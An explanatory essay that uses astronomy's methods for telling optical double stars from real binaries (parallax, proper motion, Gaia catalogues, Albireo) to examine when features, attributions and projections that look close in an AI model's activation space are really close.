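# Apparent overlap and real proximity: testing whether features and attributions that look close in an AI model are close

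## What it means for two things to look close in a picture of a model

In astronomy, two bodies are in conjunction when they appear close together in the sky from one place, however far apart they really are. Venus and Jupiter were in conjunction at 8 p.m. Philippine time on 9 June 2026, when they had the same right ascension (the sky's counterpart of longitude) and appeared 1°38′ apart, according to the *Astronomical Diary* (2026), the monthly bulletin of PAGASA, the Philippine state astronomy service. About eight hours later they appeared 1°36′ apart, roughly three times the width of a full moon. Venus was then 179 million km from Earth and Jupiter 904 million km, according to the Society for Popular Astronomy's *Watch as Venus and Jupiter swap places* (2026).

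An observer on the ground could see very little of the distance between Venus and Jupiter. The 1.6 degrees between them in the sky spans about 5 million km at the distance of Venus, but Jupiter was about 725 million km farther away, and none of that depth was visible. *10 Days of Venus and Jupiter* (Nemiroff and Bonnell, 2026), a caption for NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day, gives a looser figure of over 600 million km for the distance between the planets.

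The pairing also depended on where the observer stood. According to Universe Today's *Cosmic Tryst* (2026), an observer above Jupiter's clouds would have seen Venus and Earth less than a degree apart, while an observer on Venus would have seen Earth and Jupiter on opposite sides of the sky. Astronomers can tell such pairs from real ones because they can measure depth separately. For stars, they use parallax, the shift in a body's apparent position when the observer moves.

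People who study neural networks have a similar problem with far more dimensions. Interpretability, their field, studies what a model has learned and what drives its behaviour, whereas other kinds of testing look only at outputs. Researchers in the field have used flattened pictures for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), mentions Elman's 1991 work on a small network that read sentences word by word. Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a cloud of points spreads out most, to follow the network's internal state through a sentence.

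A check like the astronomers' might catch false closeness in pictures of a model. This test, which might be called a perspective check, would examine a pair again using a second, independent view or measurement to see whether the two still appear close. The term is an analogy, and no published interpretability method seems to use it. How well the analogy holds depends on the existing work on projections, feature geometry, attribution maps and interventions.

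### Activations, features and attributions

A neural network processes an input in layers, and the activity of each layer is a list of numbers. If the list has 4,096 entries, the layer's activity on one input is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. (In a language model, "one input" usually means one token, a word or a fragment of a word, together with the text before it.) Nobody can draw 4,096 perpendicular axes, so any drawing of the space is a projection, a map from many dimensions to few that discards some information about distance.

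A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". The further a point lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is supposed to be present. The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

Here $u \cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and $|u|$ is the length of $u$. The result doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

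A 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model that handles ordinary text presumably has to represent many more properties than that. Superposition is the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are arrows of length 1 drawn from a common centre, 120 degrees apart. Each pair of arrows then has a cosine similarity of −0.5. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readings along the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative readings recovers the active feature and its strength exactly. If two features are active at that strength, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same rule still identifies the correct two, but at half their strength. If all three are active at that strength,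 the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

Superposition works as long as few features are active at once. It works much better in large spaces, where the number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the dimension. Barez and colleagues class superposition among the core hypotheses of the field, along with the more basic assumption that models represent properties as directions. If models do use superposition, some overlap between unrelated features is unavoidable, so a cosine slightly above zero is poor evidence that two features are related.

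Superposition also makes features hard to find, since they need not line up with individual neurons. The tool that researchers have used most for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues trace the method back to earlier work on sparse coding, and date its use on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. In the standard design, feature number $i$ fires on an activation $x$ with strength

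$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

and the SAE then rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the quantities on the right so that $\hat{x}$ comes out close to $x$ while most of the $f_i$ stay at zero. The numbers $b_i$ and the vector $c$ are fixed offsets. Each feature has an encoder direction, $e_i$, which helps determine when the feature fires, and a decoder direction, $d_i$, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. These two vectors can point in different directions, because the encoder direction has to detect one feature without responding to others that overlap with it, while the decoder direction only has to contribute the right vector to the reconstruction. The distance between two features can therefore depend on whether we compare their encoder directions or their decoder directions.

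An SAE feature has no name until a person or another language model looks at the inputs on which the feature fires most strongly and writes a short label for what those inputs seem to have in common.

An attribution is a score for how much a part of the input or an internal component of the model contributed to an output. One simple method deletes a word from the input and records how far the output drops. Other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the input changes very slightly. A heatmap shows these scores across an input, often as bright patches on an image or darker shading on some words in a sentence.

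### Three ways to look close

**Neighbouring points on a map.** Researchers often present an SAE's dictionary as a two-dimensional map with one dot per feature, usually by projecting the decoder directions onto two dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, each dot replaces 4,096 coordinates with two. The simplest projection drops all but two coordinates, and a three-dimensional example is enough to show what can go wrong.

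The points (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) are 50 units apart, but a map that drops the third coordinate shows both as a single dot at (1, 2). Treated as directions, they are almost perpendicular (87 degrees apart), with a cosine similarity of 5/√12,525, or about 0.045, while on the map their cosine similarity is exactly 1. A third point, (4, 6, 0), is 5 units from (1, 2, 0) both in the original space and on the map. It is the true nearest neighbour of (1, 2, 0), but on the map (1, 2, 50) is closer. This makes (1, 2, 50) a false neighbour, a point that is near another in the picture but not in the original space.

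The third coordinate here corresponds to depth in the planet example. A real feature map leaves out much more, often in a less orderly way. Many researchers draw these maps with t-SNE or UMAP, algorithms designed to keep near neighbours together even if that distorts longer distances, so no single missing coordinate explains the result.

Two heatmaps may highlight the same pixels or words, whether they come from two outputs of one model or from two different models. Sometimes a model's heatmap is instead compared with a human expert's marking of the evidence that ought to matter. In each case, a heatmap holds one number per position, so it doesn't show what the model detected there or how the model combined it with everything else.

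Two models can produce identical heatmaps but work differently. For example, take two tiny models that each read two words. Let $a$ be 1 if the first word is present and 0 if it is deleted, and let $b$ be the same for the second word. One model outputs $a + b$ and the other outputs $a \times b$. When both words are present, deleting either one lowers the output by 1 in both models, so a heatmap made by deletion gives every word a score of 1. When only one word is present, the adding model outputs 1 and the multiplying model outputs 0.

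Two features can share a label or a cluster without being close. For example, two features labelled "legal text" might fire on different inputs, one on clauses in contracts and the other on court judgments, and push the model towards different next words. The label may accurately describe the few dozen strong examples of each feature that its writer looked at, but it doesn't record the features' directions, their weaker activations on other inputs, or their effect on the output. Similarly, a list of the features in a cluster doesn't show whether two of them were side by side or at opposite edges.

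The comparison with the sky fits the map best, because the map is a projection that removes some of the distances in an original space. A heatmap also reduces many quantities to a few, but it mostly discards information about a computation, and it isn't obvious that this information has a measurable "depth". Labels may have no geometry at all. Because a word can't be viewed from a second angle, a perspective check for labels would have to use a second kind of measurement, such as each feature's effect on the output.

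### What a mistake can cost

A reader who assumes that features that look close are close may mistake two mechanisms for one. For example, an auditor who wants to stop a model from writing insecure code might find two features next to each other on a map, with nearly the same label, and conclude that they are copies of the same feature. The auditor suppresses one of them, which stops the insecure code on inputs where that feature fires, and reports that the problem is fixed. If the other feature belongs to a separate mechanism, the model will still write insecure code in situations that activate that mechanism, and the auditor will see no reason to test those situations.

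A reader may also think a model uses evidence that it doesn't. Suppose a radiologist circles a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and a diagnostic model's heatmap highlights the same region. This overlap doesn't show that the model detected the collapse, because the region might also contain the tube that doctors inserted to treat it, and the model may be responding to the tube alone. The model would then do well on patients already being treated but miss the untreated ones, who need the diagnosis most.

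Barez and colleagues list "False Confidence from Partial or Incorrect Understanding" among the risks of relying on mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal mechanisms) for AI safety. They also urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information inside a network. That caution applies to the X-ray model, because one layer can carry a property that no later layer uses. The model could well have a feature that fires on collapsed lungs, with a sensible label and place on the map, and still base its diagnosis on the tube.

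## How astronomers tell an apparent pair of stars from a real one

A star's distance, like a planet's, isn't visible, because a dim star nearby can look the same as a brilliant star far away. Two stars that look like a pair may be orbiting each other, or they may be unrelated and lie in almost the same direction by chance. Astronomers call the second kind an optical double.

Optical doubles are common in old star lists. In 1654 the Sicilian astronomer Giovanni Battista Hodierna published a list of double stars, eleven of which modern astronomers have identified. Seven of the eleven are optical, according to *Discovery of double stars by Giovanni Battista Hodierna in 1654* (2024). One of these seven is a group of three stars that lie about 18, 160 and 600 parsecs from the Sun. (A parsec is 3.26 light years.)

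### Measuring depth with parallax

As Earth moves around the Sun, a nearby star appears to shift slightly against the more distant stars behind it, and after a year it is back where it started. The star's parallax, $\varpi$, is the angle by which it appears to shift when the observer moves sideways by one astronomical unit (au), the distance from Earth to the Sun. Astronomers measure such small angles in arcseconds (1/3,600 of a degree) or milliarcseconds (thousandths of an arcsecond), and they defined the parsec to make the conversion to distance simple:

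$$d\ \text{(parsecs)} = \frac{1}{\varpi\ \text{(arcseconds)}}$$

A parsec is 206,265 au. With these units, an angle of $\theta$ arcseconds at a distance of $d$ parsecs spans $\theta \times d$ au.

*The NEID Earth Twin Survey. II* (2025) recounts that 61 Cygni, a pair of stars, was the first star system beyond the Sun to have its distance measured, when Friedrich Bessel published its parallax in 1838. It is about 3.5 parsecs away, so its parallax is about 0.29 arcseconds, roughly the apparent width of a two-centimetre coin seen from 14 km away.

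Suppose two stars appear 10 arcseconds apart, and their parallaxes are 10 and 5 milliarcseconds. Their distances are 1/0.010 = 100 parsecs and 1/0.005 = 200 parsecs. At the distance of the nearer star, 10 arcseconds spans 1,000 au, which would be an ordinary separation for two stars in orbit around each other. But the stars are 100 parsecs apart in depth, or about 20 million au. That is about 20,000 times the separation visible on the sky, so the pair is optical.

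Parallax is much less useful for confirming a pair. When the uncertainty in a parallax is small, the resulting uncertainty in distance is roughly

$$\delta d \approx \frac{\delta \varpi}{\varpi^2}$$

so it grows with the square of the distance. The best parallaxes for large numbers of stars come from Gaia, a European Space Agency (ESA) telescope that surveyed the sky until January 2025. El-Badry, Rix and Heintz (2021), in *A million binaries from Gaia eDR3*, give a typical uncertainty of 0.12 milliarcseconds for faint stars in the early version of Gaia's third data release. For a star with a parallax of 5 milliarcseconds, this leaves the distance uncertain by about 4.8 parsecs either way, or about a million au. Two faint stars with identical measured parallaxes could therefore be orbiting each other at 1,000 au, or they could be a thousand times farther apart and have nothing to do with each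 other.

### What motion adds

Stars also drift across the sky, and this drift, called proper motion, differs from parallax in that it doesn't reverse every six months. Two stars in orbit around each other travel through the Galaxy together, so their proper motions should be nearly equal. Astronomers convert a proper motion $\mu$, in milliarcseconds per year, into a speed across the line of sight by using the parallax in milliarcseconds:

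$$v = 4.74\ \text{km/s} \times \frac{\mu}{\varpi}$$

A typical star in El-Badry and colleagues' catalogue moves across the sky at about 35 km/s relative to the Sun, which at 100 parsecs is a proper motion of 74 milliarcseconds per year. Two unrelated stars at that distance could easily differ in proper motion by tens of milliarcseconds per year, but two stars in a circular orbit around each other, 1,000 au apart and with a combined mass of five Suns, would differ by at most 4.4 milliarcseconds per year.

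Proper motion measures only a star's movement across the line of sight. Radial velocity is the star's speed along that line, and astronomers measure it from the star's spectrum. The dark lines in the spectrum shift towards blue if the star is approaching and towards red if it is receding. Unlike proper motion, radial velocity is measured directly in kilometres per second, so an error in the parallax doesn't affect it. The main drawback is that measuring a spectrum takes much more light than measuring a position, so far fewer stars have a measured radial velocity.

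The most direct evidence that two stars are a real pair is their motion around each other. Observing it is often impractical, because binaries that a telescope can resolve have orbital periods from about ten years to 100 million years, according to El-Badry and colleagues. Even 61 Cygni, one of the nearest, takes centuries to complete an orbit. Bessel could say only that its period was more than 540 years, and an orbit published in 1886 gave 783 years. Astronomers have not yet observed half of an orbit, but a 2021 analysis that drew on 200 years of positions estimated the period at 705 years, give or take 40.

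Orbital motion showed that real pairs exist. William Herschel built the first systematic catalogue of double stars, published in 1782, on the assumption that all close pairs were chance alignments. Such alignments were useful to him because a fainter star far behind a brighter one could serve as a fixed mark for measuring the brighter star's parallax. When he measured the pairs again over the following two decades, he found that some of the stars had moved around each other. In 1803 he published this evidence that chance alignment, though a reasonable default explanation for any single pair, could not explain all of them.

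### From 64 million stars to 1.26 million pairs

To build a large catalogue of real binaries, El-Badry and colleagues had to apply these checks to far more pairs than anyone could examine individually. They started with every star in the Gaia data that had a measured brightness, a parallax above 1 milliarcsecond (nominally within 1,000 parsecs), and a parallax uncertainty below both 2 milliarcseconds and a fifth of the parallax. These 64,407,853 stars can form about $2 \times 10^{15}$ pairs.

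They first required the two stars to be no more than 1 parsec apart on the sky, at the distance given by the brighter star's parallax. At wider separations, the Galaxy's tidal pull becomes comparable to the attraction between the stars, so almost no binaries survive. This cut alone reduced the list to about $10^{10}$ pairs.

Next, the parallaxes had to agree:

$$|\varpi_1 - \varpi_2| < b\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

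Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the uncertainties of the two parallaxes, and $b$ is 3 for pairs more than 4 arcseconds apart and 6 for closer pairs. If both uncertainties are 0.1 milliarcseconds and $b$ is 3, the parallaxes can differ by at most 0.42 milliarcseconds. The pair in the earlier example, with parallaxes of 10 and 5, fails because its difference is about twelve times that limit. A pair with parallaxes of 5.0 and 5.3 passes, even though the stars would be 11 parsecs apart if those values were exact.

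The proper motions had to agree as well, with an allowance for orbital motion:

$$\Delta\mu \le \Delta\mu_{\text{orbit}} + 2\sigma_{\Delta\mu}, \qquad \Delta\mu_{\text{orbit}} = 0.44\,\varpi^{3/2}\,\theta^{-1/2}$$

In this formula $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two proper motions, $\sigma_{\Delta\mu}$ is its uncertainty, and $\theta$ is the separation on the sky in arcseconds. The allowance $\Delta\mu_{\text{orbit}}$, in milliarcseconds per year, is the largest difference that a circular orbit with a total mass of five Suns would produce. It shrinks as the stars get farther apart because wider orbits are slower. For $\varpi = 10$ and $\theta = 10$, the allowance is the 4.4 milliarcseconds per year mentioned above.

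About $10^8$ pairs passed all three tests, but most were chance alignments. Many were in the crowded centre of the Milky Way or in the Magellanic Clouds. The Clouds are two small galaxies far beyond the 1,000-parsec limit, and their stars had entered the sample because of faulty parallaxes. Other pairs were in star clusters, where thousands of stars really are close together and moving together, but most don't orbit any particular neighbour. El-Badry and colleagues removed these pairs in several passes.

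| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| All possible pairs | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Separation on the sky of at most 1 parsec | about 10¹⁰ |
| Parallaxes and proper motions agree | 112,473,599 |
| Neither star has more than 30 neighbours at a similar position, distance and motion | 2,881,543 |
| Neither star belongs to another candidate pair | 1,918,362 |
| No more than one other candidate pair nearby with similar motion | 1,817,594 |
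| Estimated chance ratio, *R*, below 0.1 | 1,256,400 |

The cleaning also removed some real binaries, such as those inside clusters and those with a third star nearby. El-Badry and colleagues estimate that it removed at most about 15% of the real binaries.

### How many pairs would chance produce?

The 1.8 million pairs left after the cleaning had all passed the same tests, so those tests couldn't separate them any further. To estimate how many unrelated pairs would also pass, El-Badry and colleagues made two null models, which are comparison sets that contain no real pairs. Researchers can also build null models for features in an AI model.

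One set of chance alignments came from a simulated Milky Way that contains no binaries, so any pair the search finds in it is accidental. The other used the real stars. For each star, the team pretended that it was half a degree from its true position, about the width of a full moon, and searched for companions around the false position with the same rules. This search misses any true companion, but the number of accidental matches should stay about the same because the density of stars hardly changes over half a degree. Since two stars can match when either one is shifted next to the other, the team kept each match with a probability of one half. Lépine and Bongiorno had introduced this shifting method in 2007.

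The two null models gave similar answers. Among the 1.8 million candidates, most pairs more than about 30,000 au apart were chance alignments, while most closer pairs were real binaries. This is mostly because the number of unrelated stars that fall within a circle around a star grows roughly with the square of the circle's radius. There were about 100 times as many chance alignments at separations around 100,000 au as at around 10,000 au. The shifted catalogue matched the real candidates slightly better at wide separations, so the team used it for the rest of the work.

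They then estimated how likely each candidate was to be a chance alignment. They described every pair by seven numbers: its separation on the sky, its distance, the uncertainty in the parallax difference, the density of stars around it, its speed across the sky, and the differences in parallax and in proper motion, each divided by its uncertainty. A pair is then a point $x$ in a seven-dimensional space. At each such point, they compared the density of pairs from the shifted catalogue with the density of real candidates:

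$$R(x) = \frac{N_{\text{chance}}(x)}{N_{\text{candidates}}(x)}$$

For example, if a region contains 1,000 candidates and 40 shifted pairs, $R$ is 0.04, and about 4% of the candidates there are probably chance alignments. With 980 shifted pairs instead, $R$ is 0.98, and nearly all the candidates probably are. $R$ is close enough to a probability to use for sorting candidates, though it isn't strictly one, because both densities are estimates and their ratio can exceed 1.

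Of the candidates, 1,256,400 had an $R$ below 0.1. Treating each pair's $R$ as its probability of being a chance alignment, El-Badry and colleagues expect about 4,600 of these pairs, or 0.4%, to be false. The share is well below a tenth because most of the pairs have an $R$ far below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, they expect 870 false pairs among 1.15 million. But strict thresholds discard many real binaries at wide separations, where a real pair and an accidental one can have much the same seven numbers.

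### Checking the result with radial velocities

El-Badry and colleagues hadn't used radial velocities at any stage of the selection, so they could use these velocities to test it. They looked at candidates more than 50,000 au apart, where most pairs in the full list are chance alignments, and kept those in which Gaia had measured both stars' radial velocities to better than 10 km/s. Many of these pairs had clearly different velocities, but all the pairs with $R$ below 0.1 had nearly equal ones.

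I'd expect a ratio that merely restated the selection rules to fail this test, so it is good evidence that $R$ tracks something real.

However, the test covered only fairly bright stars, because only those had measured radial velocities, and chance alignments are rarer among bright stars. Similar velocities are also better evidence against a chance alignment than for an orbit, because two stars that formed in the same cluster and are now drifting apart would have them too.

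A second test used spectra from LAMOST, a Chinese survey that reaches fainter stars. Of 2,840 high-confidence pairs in which both stars had a LAMOST spectrum, 91 had radial velocities that differed by more than three times the uncertainty. Most of these 91 are probably not chance alignments, because their separations were distributed like those of the other pairs, while chance alignments are found mostly at wide separations. El-Badry and colleagues think that in most of these pairs, one star has a close companion that the telescope can't separate from it, and that the companion's pull changes the star's velocity.

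Hidden companions can also make astronomers reject real pairs. The proper-motion criterion rejected 22% of well-measured pairs that were 5,000 to 10,000 au apart and whose speeds across the sky differed by less than 5 km/s. Most of the rejected pairs are probably real systems of three or more stars, in which an unseen companion altered one star's motion enough to exceed the criterion's allowance for a simple orbit.

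Proper motion is also a projection. Two stars with the same velocity through space can have different proper motions if they are far enough apart on the sky, because the observer sees that velocity from two slightly different angles. In the most precisely measured part of the sample, this effect becomes important at separations beyond about 20,000 au.

### Albireo, a pair that parallax did not settle

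Albireo, in the constellation Cygnus, is a bright orange star and a fainter blue one, 34.5 arcseconds apart. Amateur astronomers have long argued over whether they are a real pair, and many hoped that the Gaia satellite would settle the question. Drimmel, Sozzetti and colleagues (2020), in *A celestial matryoshka*, explain that Gaia's second data release did not, because both stars are so bright that Gaia has trouble measuring them, and the parallaxes were too uncertain.

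The proper motions in that release were completely different, which suggested an optical double. But the orange star, Albireo A, is itself a close pair with an orbit of about 122 years. Gaia had observed it for only a small part of that orbit, so the measured proper motion mixed the motion of the whole system with the bright star's motion around its companion. To separate the two motions, Drimmel and colleagues combined more than 120 years of radial velocities with high-resolution images and with positions from Gaia and its predecessor, Hipparcos. After correction, the motions of A and B across the sky differed by only about 1.3 km/s, close to the orbital speed of about 1.4 km/s that a bound pair at that separation would have.

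The radial velocities fit less well. They differ by about 4.7 km/s, with a combined uncertainty of roughly 2.6 km/s. When Drimmel and colleagues simulated a million versions of the system that were consistent with the measurements, the stars were bound in about 0.01% of them. This figure is so low largely because A's parallax is poorly measured. A's distance is uncertain by many parsecs, so nearly every simulated version puts the stars too far apart to be bound, and would do so even if they were orbiting each other. When the team assumed the most favourable distance, the stars could be bound in 11.7% of cases.

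Drimmel and colleagues also estimated how likely two unrelated stars of this kind were to appear so close together. Hipparcos had catalogued 591 hot, blue stars of Albireo B's class within about 140 parsecs. The team calculated a 1.3 in a million chance that any given star in this group would have an unrelated one within 34.5 arcseconds, though the formula they describe gives about 4 in a million. Across all possible pairs among the 591, the expected number of such coincidences is about 0.001. Albireo's two stars also have similar distances and motions, which makes a chance alignment even less likely. The team concluded that the stars very probably formed together, whether or not they are bound now. A velocity difference of just 0.2 km/s would have carried them 20 parsecs apart in 100 million years, which is about their age.

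So "optical or bound" was too narrow a choice for Albireo, since two stars can have a common origin without orbiting each other. *Yet another star in the Albireo system* (2022) notes that the parallaxes in Gaia's later data agree to within twice their uncertainty, which leaves a bound orbit possible. It also reports another small star orbiting the brightest member of Albireo A, with a period of about 370 days. That is close to a year, the period of a parallax shift, so the wobble the small star causes could slightly bias the measured parallax. No later analysis seems to have settled whether Albireo A and B orbit each other.

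### What Gaia's fourth data release improves

ESA published Gaia's fourth data release on 2 December 2026. It uses 66 months of observations, up from 34 in the third, according to GeekRadar's *Gaia’s next star catalogue will be 40 times larger* (2026). Longer observation improves proper motions most, because it adds measurements and gives each star more time to move. As a rule of thumb, random errors in parallax shrink with the square root of the observing time, and errors in proper motion with its 1.5th power. Going from 34 to 66 months should therefore make parallaxes about 1.4 times as precise and proper motions about 2.7 times. Sahlmann (2025), Gaia's project scientist, reported before the release that proper motions had reached the expected precision at all brightnesses, and that parallaxes had exceeded it for the brighter stars.

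These gains multiply when astronomers search for pairs, because an unrelated star has to match in parallax and in both directions of proper motion. Where measurement error determines how closely the stars must match, the number of chance alignments that pass should fall by a factor of about 1.4 × 2.7 × 2.7, or roughly ten. The reduction will be smaller for close pairs, where the allowance for orbital motion matters more than measurement error.

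The release also includes, for the first time, all the individual measurements of about 2.8 billion objects, according to the Max Planck Institute for Astronomy's *A Bonanza for Astronomy* (2026). For most stars, earlier releases gave only a position, parallax and proper motion, calculated on the assumption that the star was single. With the individual positions, astronomers can test that assumption and fit an orbit where it fails. This could allow them to recover some of the triple systems that El-Badry and colleagues had to reject. Albireo will probably remain difficult, because it is so bright and the 66 months of data cover less than 5% of the 122-year orbit.

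Individual measurements of a star's position can also reveal companions that no image shows. Župić (2026), in *Gaia Data Release 4*, lists 26 systems in which a visible star orbits an unseen object that is probably a black hole; 23 of these systems were previously unknown. A search that begins with stars that look close together would miss all 26.

### What the method relies on

A star's position on the sky gives two of its three coordinates, and parallax gives the third, its distance. Sufficiently accurate parallaxes therefore show whether two stars that look close are close in space. A flat map of a model's features leaves out thousands of dimensions, so measuring one more would recover very little of the missing information.

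Astronomers also agree on what distance means. They dispute how many parsecs separate the stars of Albireo, but they would all accept the same measurement as the answer. They have more room to disagree about which relationship makes a pair "real", but they can still state exactly what a bound orbit requires. The energy of the stars' relative motion has to be less than the energy needed to pull them apart.

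The criteria work only if the uncertainties are right. El-Badry and colleagues tested Gaia's parallax uncertainties on the binaries themselves, since two stars in orbit are at almost the same distance and their parallaxes should differ only by measurement error. The published uncertainties were about right for faint stars but too small for brighter ones, generally by up to 30% for isolated stars and up to 80% for some stars with a close neighbour. If errors follow a bell curve and are 80% larger than stated, a limit of three times the stated uncertainty would reject almost 10% of real pairs, while a limit of six times would reject about 0.1%. The team therefore used the looser limit for pairs less than 4 arcseconds apart.

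Finally, astronomers have several measurements that can go wrong in different ways. Parallax and proper motion are not fully independent, because Gaia's processing fits both to the same series of positions, and a hidden companion can distort both at once. Radial velocity comes from a spectrum, so errors in those positions don't affect it, although a hidden companion still can. It can therefore expose false pairs that astronomers accepted because of bad positions.

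## Flat projections: what one view hides and a second view recovers

The points (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) coincide on a map that drops the third coordinate. A map that drops the first coordinate shows them at (2, 0) and (2, 50), their full distance of 50 apart. The second view recovers the depth that the first left out, which is the closest equivalent to parallax in pictures of a model. This works for linear projections, such as dropping coordinates or looking at a cloud of points along a fixed direction. How well it works depends heavily on the number of dimensions.

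### Visible and hidden distance

Take two points $x$ and $y$ in a $d$-dimensional space, and let $\delta = x - y$ be the difference between them. A flat picture corresponds to a plane in that space. The difference then splits into a part that lies in the plane, which the picture shows, and a part perpendicular to the plane, which it doesn't. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$|\delta|^2 = |\delta_{\text{visible}}|^2 + |\delta_{\text{hidden}}|^2$$

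The hidden term can't be negative, so a projection can never make a distance longer. The distance between two points in the picture is therefore the minimum distance between them in the space, and points that look close could be any distance apart. This assumes the picture keeps the original scale, so it can fail when software stretches an axis to fill the screen. For Venus and Jupiter, the 5 million km separation visible in the sky added less than 20,000 km to the 725 million km of hidden depth.

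A gap in a linear projection is better evidence than closeness, because the projection can hide a gap but can't create one. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) ran the language models GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B on old books. They recorded the outputs of the attention components, which move information between tokens, and the feed-forward components, which process each token separately. In linear projections of the middle layers, the averaged outputs of the two component types fell in separate regions, so they are separate in the full space too. If the regions had overlapped, the overlap would have been very little evidence either way.

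In three dimensions, a second view almost always reveals a difference that the first one hides. The hidden difference must lie along the first view's line of sight, so any view from a different angle shows some of it. But activations in the smallest version of GPT-2 have 768 dimensions, enough for 384 mutually perpendicular planes. Two points can coincide when projected onto 383 of those planes and differ only in the remaining one.

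### How many false neighbours does one view produce?

That worst case is very unlikely if the planes are random. To find out how often unrelated points look close, let $u$ be the share of the squared distance that a random plane shows:

$$u = \frac{|\delta_{\text{visible}}|^2}{|\delta|^2}$$

Only the angle between the plane and the difference matters, so we can fix the plane and choose the direction of the difference at random. One way to do this is to draw $d$ independent numbers $g_1, \dots, g_d$ from a standard bell curve and treat them as coordinates. If the picture shows the first two coordinates, then

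$$u = \frac{g_1^2 + g_2^2}{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots + g_d^2}$$

This ratio follows a Beta(1, (*d* − 2)/2) distribution, whose average is $2/d$. *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025) gives a proof that covers projections onto any number of dimensions. With two visible dimensions, the probabilities are easy to derive. The sum $g_1^2 + g_2^2$ exceeds a number $s$ with probability $e^{-s/2}$. If $W$ is the sum of the other $d-2$ squares, then $u$ exceeds $t$ exactly when $g_1^2 + g_2^2$ exceeds $tW/(1-t)$. Averaging the exponential over all values of $W$ gives $(1-t)^{(d-2)/2}$, so

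$$P(u \le t) = 1 - (1-t)^{(d-2)/2}$$

Now suppose that 10,000 points in 768 dimensions are all about the same distance apart, so that no two of them are real neighbours. The root-mean-square projected distance, a measure of the typical distance in the picture, is $\sqrt{2/768}$ or 5.1% of the true distance. Call a pair close if its distance in the picture is less than a fifth of that, or about 1% of the true distance. The threshold for $u$ is then $\frac{1}{25} \times \frac{2}{768} = \frac{0.08}{768}$, and the probability of passing is

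$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.08}{768}\right)^{383} \approx 0.0391$$

The 10,000 points form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs, so about 1.955 million pairs look close in a single view. Each further independent view keeps 3.91% of the remaining false pairs. Real neighbours pass much more often. The last column below gives the share of real pairs that pass every view if their true distance is a tenth of the usual distance.

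| Independent views | False pairs that look close in all of them | Real pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,955,000 | 98% |
| 2 | 76,500 | 96% |
| 3 | 2,990 | 95% |
| 4 | 117 | 93% |

Even four views may not be enough if real pairs are rare. If the collection has 100 real pairs, about 93 would remain after four views, along with 117 false ones, so more than half of the final list would be wrong. A fifth view would reduce the false pairs to about 5 and keep about 91 of the real ones.

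The calculation only needs the distances to be roughly equal. At most 769 points can be exactly equidistant in 768 dimensions, but when every coordinate is drawn from a bell curve, pairwise distances typically vary by only 2 or 3%, which hardly changes the result. Real activations are much less uniform, so the counts are illustrative and don't predict the results for any particular model. They are also averages over many random choices of planes, so a single set of views could give somewhat more or fewer.

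The 3.91% barely depends on the dimension, since the formula approaches $1 - e^{-0.04}$, or 3.92%, as $d$ grows. But a flat projection leaves out more of the distance in higher dimensions. On average, a random plane preserves two thirds of the squared distance in three dimensions, but only 0.26% in 768.

### Why principal components aren't independent views

Researchers rarely choose their planes at random. The usual linear method is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average from all the points, then finds the direction of largest variance, which is the first principal component. The second is the direction of largest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. In matrix terms, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. A flat PCA picture normally uses the first two components. Of all planes,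 the one they span preserves the most squared distance between points, averaged over all pairs.

That average can be very misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report that the first component alone accounts for about 97% of the variance at a middle layer of GPT-2. Nearly all of this variance comes from the first token of each text, where a few coordinates take enormous values. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token and recomputed the components, the first one accounted for only 3.9%. In a plot of the original components, then, one axis mostly separates first tokens from all the others, which crowd together whatever they mean.

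Delisle and Tan also measured GPT-2's prediction error after replacing its value along this component with an average. Using the average over all tokens raised the error from 3.93 to 4.73 nats per token. Using the average for each token's position raised it only to 3.933, so GPT-2 gets almost no information from the axis that dominates the picture except each token's position in the text.

Leaving out the first token doesn't fix the problem in every model. It reduced the first component's share only from 92% to 88% in Pythia-160M and left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The share also varies between layers of Pythia-160M. It is 5% where tokens enter the network, above 90% in layers 3 to 7, and 45% in layer 10. In untrained copies of the same network it stays around 4 to 5%, so the high shares come from training.

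A property can also be missing from the leading components even though the model relies on it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify each input by two yes-or-no properties, an easy one that depended linearly on the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network got both right on new examples, but in its last hidden layer the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The leading components showed clear clusters for the easy property and no visible organisation by the hard one. Two inputs that the network classified differently on the hard property could therefore appear side by side in a plot of those components.

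Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve this. Lampinen and colleagues point out that ignoring variance would just replace one bias with another. The network's two outputs can depend on at most two directions in that layer, so most directions are irrelevant to its behaviour.

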